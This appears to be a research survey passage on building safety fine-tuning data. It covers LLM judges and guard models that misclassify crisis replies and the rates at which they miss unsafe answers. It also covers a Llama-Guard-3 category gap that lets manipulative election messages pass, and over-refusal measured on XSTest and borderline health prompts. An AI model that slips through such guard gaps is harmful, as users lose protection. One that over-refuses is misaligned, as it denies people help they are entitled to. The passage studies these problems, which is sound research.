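Judging a chatbot's reply to a crisis is harder than detecting the crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three judges agreed on whether a crisis was present in all but 204 of 3,000 cases, but disagreed more about how well the chatbot had responded. Lyu and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B judge replies by the clinicians' rules. Of the 65 replies that contained a crisis resource, it marked 55 as needing one. When asked only whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, the same model answered correctly for 54. If this judge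 had been used to filter training data, it would have discarded most of the replies that met the requirement.

Lyu and colleagues' alternative asks the model narrow factual questions, searches the text for 988 and 911 (the US crisis and emergency numbers), and applies the clinicians' rules in code. It never makes the judge's mistake about crisis resources. But it raised false crisis alarms 48.1% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the judge, partly because it treats any uncertain sign of a crisis as real.

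Guards can also mistake good replies for harmful ones because the two share vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists support for people who self-harm among the legitimate texts that risk being flagged, so a filter may remove the replies that a developer most wants in the training set. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) examined 3,107 apparent errors by a guard that checks chatbots' replies. About two thirds were real mistakes, including some on replies that refuse at first and then comply. Wrong labels in the tests accounted for 19.4% and disagreements about policy for 18.1%, and some errors were counted under two causes.

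A guard model cannot enforce a policy that its categories leave out. *Safety for Whom?* points out that Llama-Guard-3's elections category covers only false information about how elections work. A manipulative campaign message without such claims could pass, although the developer's policy forbids it.

Missed unsafe answers may do more damage than false alarms. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a method that puts a special prompt before training examples with an unwanted trait, to keep the trait from appearing elsewhere. When 5% of the supposedly clean examples had the trait, it appeared elsewhere 7.3 percentage points more often, and at 50% the increase was 36.5 points. False alarms made comparatively little difference. In safety training, they could matter more if they removed a whole type of reply, such as support after self-harm.

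The number of bad answers that get past a guard also depends on how the developer samples the answers. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards, and one of the better balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The table assumes a guard that misses 10% of unsafe answers to the dog question and flags 10% of safe ones. It uses the earlier rates of 5 unsafe answers in 100 with the instruction to refuse and 70 in 100 without it.

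| Per 1,000 answers | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers written | 50 | 700 |
| Unsafe answers accepted | 5 | 70 |
| Safe answers accepted | 855 | 270 |
| Unsafe share of the training set | 0.6% | 21% |

Refusal steering therefore makes a mediocre guard much less dangerous. A developer who omits the refusal instruction to stay closer to the model's own mix of safe answers needs a far better guard.

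### What rewriting leaves out

Rewriting can preserve details such as numbers well. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 91,953 rewritten scientific abstracts with the originals and found that, for each of 23 model versions, at least half of the rewrites kept every number. Up to half of a version's rewrites could still have lost at least one, and numbers in an abstract are easier to recognise as important than a piece of advice is.

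Models preserve arguments less well. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had revised after feedback from an expert. Three language models received the same first drafts and feedback. They changed the meaning more than the students did, even when told to correct only the grammar or make minimal edits. In one essay, the student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

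The main measure of meaning compares numerical representations of whole texts, which also change with style, so the average shift may overstate how much content is lost. But Yang and colleagues' template gives the model more freedom to drop or soften content than a request to correct grammar does.

In an invented example, a user tells the chatbot that they are thinking about suicide and have the means at hand. A clinician replaces the chatbot's answer with this:

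"I'm glad you told me. Call 988 now, before you do anything else. You don't need to know what to say."

The chatbot rewrites it:

"I'm so sorry you're in this much pain, and I'm glad you reached out. You deserve support. Talking to someone you trust or a mental-health professional can help."

The rewrite is kind and sounds like the chatbot, but it no longer tells the user to call 988 now. A safety guard would probably accept it, because nothing in it is harmful. It might even score better on perplexity than the clinician's version. It refers the user to a professional but gives no crisis resource, and the clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study required both in such a reply.

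A search for "988" would catch this omission but miss "You can always call 988 if things get worse", which keeps the number but tells the user to wait. The check has to cover the action and its timing as well as the number. Falling back on the original answer helps only if the check detects that something is missing.

### Dividing the work between people and the model

A person could decide the content and let the model word it. For the crisis reply, a clinician would list what the answer must include (call 988, do it now) and what it must leave out (any dose of a medicine). The model would write the reply, and a separate check would cover each item. Researchers have tested parts of this approach. Lyu and colleagues turned clinicians' decisions into rules that a program can apply, but used the rules to check a chatbot's replies, not to build training data. Zhu and colleagues fixed the content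 with a reference answer and used the model's own probabilities to soften the wording, but did not test safety. Neither study shows that a model trained on replies made from a clinician's list would be safer.

The main drawback is the expert time required. The two clinicians rated all 94 cases separately, and more than half of the cases then had to go through a procedure for settling disagreements. Rules can also make a system too cautious. After Lyu and colleagues revised their rules and reworded the factual questions, the system blocked 16.0% of replies to a set of borderline health prompts, up from 6.0%. Most of the increase came from the reworded questions.

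The model could also draft the reply and a person edit it. Ren and colleagues' "minimal change" experiment was similar, but GPT-4 did the editing and the questions covered maths, code and common sense. Using human editors for safety replies is plausible but has less direct support. A person would have to attend to every reply, and the draft may influence the editor. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people who wrote without one. They felt that the essay was less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with it. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may already have differed from the others.

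People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of unaided writers. An editor of crisis replies could therefore list the necessary instructions before reading the draft. A missing "call 988 now" is easier to notice in a list than in a fluent, sympathetic paragraph.

The approach with the best evidence is to use external text only where the model fails to write a good response itself, though most of that evidence comes from maths. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (2024) used the reference answer only where the model's own was wrong, and the model learned to identify unanswerable questions without losing its other abilities. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added a rewriting step. The model attempts each problem ten times, and one correct answer becomes the training target. If all ten attempts fail, the model sees the expert's solution and tries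 ten times to retell it. The expert's text becomes the target only if those attempts fail too.

| Source of the target | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's unaided answer | 28,752 | 26,947 |
| Model's retelling | 11,620 | 16,335 |
| Expert's text | 7,634 | 4,719 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, this mixture raised Qwen's average on five maths tests to 30.3%, compared with 23.2% for the expert solutions alone. Llama scored 19.1% with the mixture and 11.4% with the expert solutions, which was below its score before training. With a different loss, Qwen gained about two points when only unaided answers or only retellings replaced expert text, and 5.4 points when both were used. The method requires up to 20 attempts per problem. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the mixture protected abilities outside maths.

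*Safety for Whom?* tried an easier substitute in safety training, using a general refusal from a pool wherever the model had failed to write an acceptable one. This kept every prompt in the training set, but the borrowed refusals were not specific to the request. When the training mix also contained another model's helpful answers to harmless prompts, borrowing refusals raised over-refusal on XSTest by ten percentage points, to 25.2%. When the helpful answers were the model's own, borrowing made little difference, and the rate was 4.4%.

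For a crisis reply, the developer would need a person to list the instructions the reply must include, so that the developer could tell when the model's own version had failed. The model could then word most of the replies, and the developer would keep the clinician's exact text wherever the model repeatedly left out an instruction. Nobody in these studies has trained a model on that combination.
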